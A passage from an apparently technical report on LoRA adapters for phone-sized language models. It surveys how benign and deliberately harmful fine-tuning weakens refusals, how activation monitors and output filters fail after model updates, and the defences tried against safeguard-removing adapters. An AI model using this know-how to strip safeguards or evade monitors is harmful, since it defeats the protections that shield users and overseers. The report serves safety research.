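Sending the adapter instead of the model cuts traffic by a factor of about 300, avoiding 15,946 TB. Quantising the adapter cuts the remaining traffic by another factor of six, but this avoids only a further 45 TB. At 50 megabits per second, the full model would take about 43 minutes to download, the 16-bit adapter nine seconds and the 2-bit adapter just over one second. Few phone owners would notice the difference between the two adapters, but a developer who sends frequent updates, or many adapters per phone, would save traffic each time by quantising them.

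Each phone still has to obtain the base model once, and phones normally hold a quantised copy. At four bits per weight, the model would be about 4 GB, which reduces the total in the first row to 4,000 TB. A million copies of a 26-byte adapter take up 26 MB, less than one copy of the 54 MB file.

A harmful adapter would need the same amount of traffic as a useful one of the same rank and precision, because the calculation does not depend on what the adapter does.

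## Do the base model's safeguards survive an ordinary adapter?

Ordinary fine-tuning, on harmless data for a legitimate task, can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2023. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa et al., 2026) cites their work for the finding that LoRA training on harmless data can raise a model's rate of harmful answers from under 5% to over 40%.

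Later studies disagree about how often this happens and how bad it gets. In 2026 some researchers measured large losses, others saw the harm fade as training went on, and one group found that refusals became more common. The disagreement comes partly from differences in the training data and partly from how researchers judge whether an answer is harmful.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

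Meta's Llama-3.1-8B normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained a LoRA adapter for it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. With the adapter attached, the model answered the same request with a numbered plan. After the same amount of training on GSM8K's school maths problems instead, it still refused.

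The Alpaca adapter may have destroyed the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have changed only the response. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers passing between a model's layers. They trained probes on each of eight original models with 8 to 32 billion weights, froze the probes, and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models, 120 of which they had made with LoRA.

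The probes read each model at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer. The second token is part of the chat template, the fixed markers that software puts around a user's message. At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, and to 87% in the others.

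Models whose compliance had risen more showed less separation before the answer (correlation −0.87). Within a single model, the harmful requests it complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless side. So the information that a request is harmful survives ordinary fine-tuning, at least on the requests Cao and colleagues used, but the state from which the model starts its answer changes. They do not claim that this change causes the compliance, since the two might only occur together.

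Refusals are fragile because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. A model will usually go on to refuse if it opens with "I can't" and to help if it opens with "1."

It is less obvious why maths or everyday instructions should affect the answer to a harmful request at all. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, argue that harmless prompts partly activate the same directions in the weights as harmful ones, so training on the harmless prompts alters what the harmful ones produce. The first training step shows how. LoRA starts with B at zero, so this step changes only B. Let x be a layer's input from a harmless example, g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η the step size. For an input x′ from a harmful request, one step of plain gradient descent changes the layer's output by

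−ηg × (Ax · Ax′)

where the dot multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The harmful request escapes the change only if Ax and Ax′ are perpendicular. Just before the answer, both requests end in the same template marker, so their inputs probably overlap a good deal. A step that makes a helpful opening more likely after the harmless request will then tend to do the same after the harmful one.

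The direction of an adapter's change to the weights matters as well as its size. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, and found that it gave more harmful answers in Korean afterwards. When they replaced the adapter with random changes of the same size in every part of the model, they detected no such rise.

Li, Si and colleagues also report that probes trained on the original Llama-2-chat-7B lost more than 10% of their accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, but the probes read harmful prompts together with safe answers, so the drop is consistent with a change that occurs near the answer and does not affect the request.

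Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, identify a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that produce refusals. During fine-tuning, the model's representations of harmful requests drift away from those directions, the directions rotate, and the updates for the new task run partly along them. They measured these changes after training on 10 harmful examples, so the results are better evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary adapters.

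### The conflicting results of 2026

Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with rank-16 LoRA on a range of harmless datasets, and report results for 12 of them. Before fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers 1% to 5% of the time on three sets of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the averages were 19% to 31%.

These averages combine very different results from different datasets. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 0.8% of the time after training to sort news articles by topic, and 85.6% after training on OpenHermes, a general instruction collection. Cao and colleagues similarly found that Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of the LoRA runs that used it on their seven main models, while maths and medical questions mostly left compliance within a few points of its starting level. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance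 rose by 23 to 35 points after maths training.

Compliance also depends partly on chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, it typically varied by 5 points and in one case by 26. A single training run can therefore give a misleading picture of a dataset.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) reached a much milder conclusion in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study that they carried out at the National Research Council Canada for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They trained four models on five datasets with four LoRA settings each, 80 runs in all, and tested each run after each of its five passes through the data. The test had 1,840 harmful requests, and they scored the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

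Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the fifth pass, the two 8-billion-weight models were roughly as safe as before. Qwen3-4B, which started with 27.0% of its answers flagged, often improved. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended up worse on average. Accuracy at the new task was usually highest after the last pass, so a developer who picks the most accurate adapter would tend to get one trained past the recovery. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why the recovery happens.

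*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports contrary results. One pass of ordinary LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 82% to 95%, while Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 100% to 99%. By contrast, *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports that seven models complied with 94% to 100% of harmful requests after LoRA training on only 10 harmless examples.

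| Study | Models | Harmless training | What counts as a failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliev and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B | 12 datasets | An answer that a moderation model judges harmful | 1% to 5% | 19% to 31% on average |
| Cao and colleagues, LoRA runs | Eight models, 8 to 32 billion weights | 1,600 examples from each of five datasets | An answer that a language model judges compliant | 1% to 24% | 0.3% to 92% |
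| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 1B and 8B, Qwen3 4B and 8B | Four datasets with checkable answers, most accurate adapter | An answer that Llama Guard 3 flags | 5% to 27% | 4% to 49% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | A request the model does not refuse | 18%, 0% | 5%, 1% |
| Nikkumbh and colleagues | Tiny Aya, 3.35 billion weights | 1,800 instructions in three languages | An answer that Qwen3Guard flags | English 7%, Korean 5% | English 8%, Korean 18% |
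| *Skin-Deep* | Seven models, 3 to 14 billion weights | 10 examples | A harmful request the model complies with | 0% to 84% | 94% to 100% |

The length of training explains some of this. Cao and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, about where the Canadian results would predict the most damage. Nikkumbh and colleagues found no detectable rise in English after three passes, but a 4.8-point rise when they halved the training. Length cannot explain everything, because Li, Liu and colleagues also trained for a single pass, on data similar to Cao and colleagues', and saw refusals rise.

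### How measurement adds to the conflict

Some answers that researchers count as harmful are nonsense. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, the models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. For the most accurate ARC adapters, the flagged share rose from 27.0% to 48.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% on Qwen3-8B.

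The same problem may inflate some of Aliev and colleagues' figures, because many of their datasets have short, fixed answers and an automatic judge scored the results. For Llama-3-8B trained on ARC, they report 41.7% harmful answers in their main results and 8.6% in a second comparison, which suggests that this number is unstable, whatever the cause. But short answers can't explain the results for OpenHermes or Dolly, which contain ordinary written instructions and produced some of the highest rates of harmful answers.

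A model can also stay harmless without refusing. If it answers a harmful request by explaining the risks and suggesting help, a refusal test counts that as a failure but a harm test does not. After Alpaca training, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found more compliance than harmfulness in every model, and in Llama-3.2-1B the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Nikkumbh and colleagues saw English refusals fall by 5.3 points with no detectable rise in flagged answers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that in models trained on harmful examples, freezing certain layers reduced the answers that Llama Guard flagged but did not restore refusals.

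The choice of test questions can reverse a conclusion about safety. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one of the Canadian team's four question sets and less safe on another.

Reported refusal rates differ even for the unadapted models. Li, Liu and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 82% for Llama-3.2-3B. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) measured about 97% for the same model on AdvBench, using a list of common phrases to identify refusals. If 82% is too low, part of the apparent improvement to 95% may be refusals that the test failed to recognise before training. *Skin-Deep* reports that the unadapted Llama-3.1-8B complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7% in Cao and colleagues' test.

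Nikkumbh and colleagues checked the automatic judges against human readers, who read Tiny Aya's Korean answers without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Three native speakers from outside the team all found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. The classifier Qwen3Guard measured a rise of 14.1 points on the same run. One of the researchers also read a set of answers and did not detect a rise. The damage appears to be real, but the classifier overstated it.

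### What holds for models of phone size

Most phone models have 1 to 5 billion weights, so studies of larger models are only indirect evidence about them. The direct evidence comes from a handful of models and does not support a single figure for how much the safeguards weaken. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They found the effect of harmless training so inconsistent across datasets and settings that they added unsafe examples to get a usable test.

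In the Canadian study, Llama-3.2-1B was the only small model with a lasting average rise in flagged answers. Llama Guard flagged 10.7% to 17.1% of its answers after fine-tuning, depending on the task, up from 9.4%. The smallest models might be the most fragile, but with only one model, the effect of size cannot be separated from that of its other characteristics. The differences between unadapted models were often larger than the effect of an adapter. Qwen3-4B started with nearly three times as many flagged answers as Llama-3.2-1B, and after training on maths it had fewer.

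Testing in one language is not enough to show that safeguards survive an adapter. Tiny Aya's flagged answers in Korean more than tripled while English barely changed, and the same thing happened when Nikkumbh and colleagues removed all Korean examples from the training data. They trained the model to write one-sentence news summaries, a typical job for a task adapter on a phone. The summaries improved, but the share of Korean answers that were flagged still rose by 4.5 points.

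How much this matters depends on what the app lets people type. A film-tagging adapter may learn to answer everything with a tag, and a summarise button gives a user little opportunity to ask for dangerous instructions. A general chat assistant is more exposed to such requests, and its adapter would probably train on the kind of open-ended instructions that weakened refusals most in Cao and colleagues' tests.

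### Repairing an adapter or limiting its training

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects an adapter after ordinary training. It compares two versions of the base model, one from before the developer trained it to follow instructions and behave safely, and one from after:

V = W after − W before

The directions in V are roughly the ones that matter for safety. For each layer, SafeLoRA calculates PBA, where P keeps only the part of the adapter's correction that lies along those directions. If PBA differs too much from BA, SafeLoRA uses PBA instead. P can be multiplied into B, so the adapter's file stays the same size. The method needs no extra training or data, but it does need the earlier version of the model, which a vendor has and an outside developer may not.

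Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on their own adapters. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths, the most accurate corrected adapter reduced the share of flagged answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lost less than one point of accuracy. On science questions, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B lost 8 points of accuracy. Qwen3-8B on the same questions became less accurate and less safe, with flagged answers rising from 5.7% to 9.7%. A developer therefore has to test the corrected adapter for each model and task.

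SaLoRA acts during training instead. Li, Si and colleagues run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and find the main directions, U, in each layer's output. They then pass the adapter's correction through a fixed matrix

C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. C removes whatever the adapter would have added along U, so training can alter the output only in other directions. This makes training harder, so the method also calculates special starting values for A and B from the task's data.

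In Li, Liu and colleagues' comparison, SaLoRA raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate to 99%, compared with 95% for ordinary LoRA. It is hard to judge SaLoRA from this result because ordinary LoRA had not weakened the model's safeguards. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues gave both methods a harder test, in which 5% of the training examples were unsafe. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that the models did not refuse.

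| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 1.4% |

SafeLoRA worked on one model and failed on the other. CSULoRA, the method proposed by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, also uses V, but it shrinks the parts of the adapter that lie outside V's main directions instead of removing them. On Llama-3.2-3B, CSULoRA lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.8 points. The experiment used unsafe data, so it does not show how the methods rank for ordinary adapters.

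*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further than SaLoRA by restricting the adapter so that it adds nothing for the inputs that a sample of harmful prompts produces in the original model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with maths training, this cut the average harmful score to 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and accuracy was 2 points higher. The restriction depends on the sample, and a new kind of harmful request may produce inputs that the sample did not cover.

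A simpler repair is to mix refusals into the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues took 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals and added five copies of each to the harmless examples. SafeGrad, which adjusts each training step to avoid conflict with safety examples, had cut the Korean rise from 12.7 to 4.4 points. Adding the refusals cut it further, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A phone could do the same when training a personal adapter, because it can generate the refusals with the base model it already has.

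### HyperSafe's side network

HyperSafe adds a small network beside the adapted model without changing the model itself. The side network reads the model's internal activity as the model processes a prompt, and scores the prompt between 0 and 1. If the score is high, the system refuses. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

A side network made for one adapter might be inaccurate for another, so Aliev and colleagues generate a new one for each adapter. They run 50 harmless prompts from the new task through the adapted model and average the activity in each layer. A hypernetwork turns those averages into the side network's weights in a single pass. To train the hypernetwork, they first fine-tuned the base model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each.

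On all 12 datasets held back for testing, harmful answers fell below 1%. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen2-7B, although accuracy at sorting news fell by 3.5 points on the Llama model. Retraining the adapted model on a single safety example instead also reduced harmful answers on Llama-3-8B to low levels, but lowered its accuracy to 54.0%.

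The side network has 3% to 4% as many weights as the base model. At the same proportion, a side network for Qwen3-1.7B would take up about 100 to 140 MB at 16 bits, three or four times the size of the 35 MB adapter it would be used with. Aliev and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion weights. A phone with several adapters would need a side network for each.

### Do safeguards outside the weights carry over better?

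An external filter that checks only the user's request produces the same result whichever adapter the phone attaches, because the adapter changes neither the filter nor the request. Apple's guardrails, which also apply to adapted models, include a filter of this kind.

Filters that check the model's answers are less stable, because the adapter changes those answers. After Tiny Aya was fine-tuned, the share of its answers to harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged rose by 5.5 percentage points in Korean and 3.7 in English. An app that blocked flagged answers would block some of these needlessly.

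Even a filter that works as well with an adapter as without one misses some harmful requests. Aliev and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion weights, missed 6.5% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench set and 53.6% of those in BeaverTails. These misses matter more when the model behind the filter refuses less often. On AdvBench, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests before fine-tuning and 23.3% on average after it. If the filter and the model failed independently, about 0.01% of AdvBench requests would pass the filter and get a harmful answer before fine-tuning, and about 1.5% would after it.

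Detectors that read a model's internal activity seem well suited to phones, since they are tiny and the model has already done most of the computation. But they depend on that activity meaning the same thing after the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained detectors for four purposes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and then changed the models. He counted any fall in a detector's AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

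| Change to the model | Detectors with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Quantisation alone | 1.9% |
| LoRA adapter | 43.3% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the model | 43.2% |
| LoRA adapter trained on a quantised model | 53.8% |

Detectors for private information were affected most, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for detectors of harmful requests. Merging made almost no difference, as one would expect.

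*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, November 2026) showed that a detector can fail even when its AUC hardly moves. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working detector also needs a threshold, and an update can push the scores of harmless prompts across it without changing that order. In their worst case, a detector set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 15.12% after the update, up from 1.01%. In one other case, the detector became too permissive. Shire and Kim's main tests replaced one public version of a model with another, so they don't measure how often a LoRA adapter would cause this failure.

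Cao and colleagues' results are more encouraging, possibly because their probes read the model at a different point. Duan's detectors read the final token of the formatted prompt, which is probably at or near the point where Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts the activity. Cao and colleagues' probes at the end of the request kept at least 97.7% accuracy with the original threshold in every fine-tuned model. They did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources, keeping a median of 84% of the original separation in models with weakened refusals.

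Both kinds of failure have known repairs. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and calculated how to map the new model's activity back onto the old model's, which repaired all 111 of the failed detectors he tried it on. Shire and Kim found that this mapping often left the share of false alarms wrong, but that resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought it back to about 1%. A vendor could do this once for a task adapter and send the new threshold with the file, but for a personal adapter the phone would have to do it after each round of training.

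### What compression does to safeguards

Duan's results suggest that quantising the base model alone does little harm to detectors. The effect of combining quantisation with an adapter is less clear. Large drops were more common when he trained the adapter on a quantised model, but he tried only one kind of adapter with quantisation and three kinds at full precision, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

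A working detector also doesn't show that the model still refuses. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of compressed models in which a harm detector's ability to rank requests did not guarantee that the model would refuse them.

Duan compressed the base model, not the adapter. Compressing the adapter adds small errors to BA, which could weaken refusals further or partly restore them by shrinking a change that had weakened them. David and colleagues found that heavy compression reversed an adapter's effect on maths, so a refusal test on the full-precision adapter doesn't show how the compressed file that phones will download behaves.

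## Can a base model resist an adapter made to remove its safeguards?

Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it in 2023, and Meta had invested heavily in safety training for the chat version. Lermen and colleagues undid that training with an adapter that cost less than $200, including GPU rental and training data. The chat model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests without the adapter, but only five of them (0.6%) with it.

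The adapter did no measurable damage to the model's other abilities. The model's score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, went from 62% to 63%. Lermen and colleagues withheld the adapter, the data and the exact method. They knew of no technique that provably removed unsafe abilities from a model without damaging it. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but few have held up well when others tested them.

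### The gap grows with the model

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from two newer families of models, Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, but the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

A model that complies is dangerous only if its answers are any good, so Dombrowski and colleagues multiply two measurements:

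effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a biology test × share of dangerous requests it complies with

The test is the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to weapons. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, so the score reflects knowledge rather than willingness to answer. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the model with its safeguards removed and the original.

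The gap widened with size in both families. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. If these two models complied with 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capability would be 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tested only those would miss the growing risk. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

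The measure probably overstates the danger of small models. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random and never refused would score 0.25. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. The smallest Llama model's 55% is only nine points higher.

Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with the largest losses in small models. Removing them with a technique that needs no training left answer quality almost unchanged.

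### What a defence has to achieve

A developer builds the defence once, before release. Whoever downloads the model then chooses the training data, the method and how long to train. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, a defence they presented in 2026, write the ideal solution as a contest:

choose θ to minimise the largest value of L_harm(A(θ)) over all attacks A, while keeping L_cap(θ) ≤ ε

Here θ is the released weights and A(θ) is the weights after an attack. L_harm measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers, L_cap measures its errors on ordinary tasks, and ε is the small loss of ability the developer will accept.

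Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large model, because every small adjustment to θ would require a new search through complete attacks. Developers therefore design defences against simplified attacks that require less computation, which real attacks may not resemble. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defences tested by other researchers lasted only several hundred training steps. They argue that enough training can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make removal more laborious.

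### Training against simulated attacks

AntiDote's stand-in is a hypernetwork, the same kind of network that Augenstein and colleagues used to generate personal adapters. This one generates hostile adapters. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The model processes a harmful request. The hypernetwork reads the activity in the model's layers and outputs a hostile adapter. Training adjusts the hypernetwork so that the model, with this adapter attached, prefers a harmful answer to a safe one.
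2. The hypernetwork stays fixed while training teaches the model to prefer the safe answer despite the hostile adapter. Separately, with the hostile adapter removed, the model practises ordinary tasks so that it stays useful.

In the second phase, the safety loss for each request is

−log σ(s − h)

where s and h are the log-probabilities of the safe and harmful answers with the hostile adapter attached, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.69 when the model finds both answers equally likely, and falls to 0.05 when s is greater than h by 3. The hypernetwork tries to raise h relative to s, and the model tries to do the reverse.

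Generating an adapter takes much less time than one step of fine-tuning, so the model can face a new attack for each request. Sanyal and colleagues needed only three GPUs. They tested ten models by fine-tuning them on data that was one-fifth harmful. The table shows what percentage of answers from four of these models were unsafe afterwards. Booster and TAR are earlier defences that also simulate attacks.

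| Model | Ordinary training | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.6B | 31.5 | 24.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7 | 25.8 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

AntiDote had the lowest score on nine of the ten models, and its best results were on the two smallest, which would fit on a phone. It did slightly worse than Booster and TAR against some prompt-only attacks, such as burying a harmful request among harmless instructions. Sanyal and colleagues think this is because AntiDote learns to counter unusual activity inside the model, and these prompts make that activity look normal. The fine-tuning test was also fairly easy, since four-fifths of the data was harmless, while a real attacker could use only harmful examples.

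Most defences simulate short attacks because long ones cost too much to repeat at every training step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a long attack, records the total change δ that it made to the weights, and reuses δ for many steps of defence. The model then trains to minimise

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

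where L is the loss on safe answers and α sets the balance between the attacked and intact models.

PATCHER's main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a phone-sized model, and full fine-tuning, which gives the attacker more freedom than an adapter does. In the best case, the model defended with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18.2% of AdvBench requests after the attack, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. With a different set of attack data, the defended model's rate was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training. The headline reductions of 53% to 68% all come from the more favourable set. TAR did worse than ordinary training, at 91.2%.

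PATCHER's own mathematics gives a reason to doubt that it would withstand a much longer attack. Each defence step follows an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights, and the paper derives an upper limit on the error in that estimate. Under its assumptions, the limit is approximately

η × (M₋T + M₊G(T − S))

where T is the length of the real attack, S is the length of the simulated one, η is the step size, and M₋, M₊ and G are constants that depend on the model and data. The second term vanishes when S equals T and grows as the real attack outlasts the simulated one. An upper limit doesn't prove that the defence fails, but the developer has to choose S before the attacker chooses T.

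### Making harmful training destroy ability

Another approach lets the attacker's training succeed but makes it ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_c the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. One small step of harmful training changes the ordinary loss by about

−η(g_c · g_h)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so training the model to give harmful answers raises its ordinary loss and makes it worse at other tasks.

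*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) describes three defences built on this idea. SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients directly oppose each other. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this behaviour should also damage its ability to follow instructions. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message.

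Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. With CTRAP in place, the model's accuracy on a set of general questions fell from 57.4% to 50.1% during the attack, but its harmfulness score rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker would have ended up with a harmful model that was slightly less capable than before.

The weakness is that the developer trained the gradients to oppose each other only at certain weights. As the attack moves the weights away from these, both gradients change and may stop opposing each other.

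### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning dangerous material at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A gentler version used a small classifier to check flagged documents and put harmless ones back. This took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and it caused no visible loss of ability in other subjects.

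The filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. The tests covered both adapters and full fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid another defence that suppresses knowledge after training.

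The computing cost of such an attack is low. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps of tampering may cost only tens of dollars. Good training data could be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

Filtering fails if someone puts the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they performed well. Adding the rival defence prevented this, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt.

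In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the main result using the same models (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*). They found a change to the weights that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same but alters how quickly it learns. After 293 training steps, the unfiltered model got 68.9% of its training questions right and the filtered model got 58.5%. With the change, the filtered model got 69.3%.

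On questions outside the training set, the filtered model scored 54.0% after the change and the unfiltered model scored 60.0%, so the gap narrowed but may not have closed. A similar change to the unfiltered model slowed it down until it looked more resistant than the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. Their experiment shows that slow relearning alone is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. However, it was much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' experiment and had only three runs per model, so it does not show that the result of the longer experiment would also disappear.

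### The stress test of October 2026

The October 2026 version of Zloczower and colleagues' paper surveys fifteen defences. Twelve are mainly meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and the other three are SEAM, SDD and CTRAP. All fifteen are designed for a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains only briefly.

They tested six of the defences on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Each attack trained an adapter with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. They ran every combination of defence and model at three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, making 72 defended runs. A separate model scored answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how useful the answers were to the person asking.

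In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 and the smallest was 0.022. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, and the rise took about as much training as in the undefended model.

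The table shows four results at the highest learning rate, including the main exceptions. Vaccine and VAA train the model to stay safe under small disturbances. Ability is the average accuracy on four sets of general multiple-choice questions.

| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Ability at release | Ability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
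| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low at all three learning rates. But it also lowered the model's ability score by 24 points, from 66.4%, before any attack. Few developers would release a model with that loss. On Qwen3, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but the attacked model scored close to chance on the general questions. An attacker would have little use for it, so the defence partly worked.

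The attack was simple and used the same data and method throughout, without tailoring them to any defence, so a more determined attacker might do better. A longer attack might also have broken VAA on Zephyr. On the other hand, the researchers ran each combination only once at each learning rate and had to adapt one defence from a different task. They did not test AntiDote, TAR or SEAM, so AntiDote's good scores still come only from its own developers, who used a milder attack.

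### Suppressed behaviour and missing knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in its weights. This is why Dombrowski and colleagues could remove the safeguards with little effect on biology scores. An adapter that removes refusals only has to make the model use knowledge it already has. If that knowledge is missing, the attacker has to supply it through training data or the prompt.

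A small phone model has less specialist knowledge than a large one. Removing its refusals may produce confident answers to questions about weapons, but those answers are more likely to be wrong. The safety gap results support this, although they come from a multiple-choice test and not from people trying to carry out a model's instructions.

Many kinds of harm need no specialist knowledge. The Llama 2 model stripped of its safeguards wrote advice on manipulating a partner who wanted to leave, and a fake newspaper article that played down the dangers of smoking. That model had 70 billion weights, but harassment, deception and abuse mostly require a model that writes fluently and doesn't refuse. A smaller model on a phone could plausibly produce such text with a harmful adapter.

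Data filtering is least useful against these harms. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering may therefore protect a small model best against misuse that depends on precise facts, where the model was already least capable.

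A phone assistant may also have access to search results or documents, which can supply facts the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker limited extra help, since a person who can find the text can also read it. The model could still explain or summarise difficult material for them.

### Switching off the filter

An external filter is separate software, so a person who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Casper and colleagues describe disabling one as trivial for such a user. The model's developer can supply a filter with the weights, and honest app developers may well use it, but the model runs without it.

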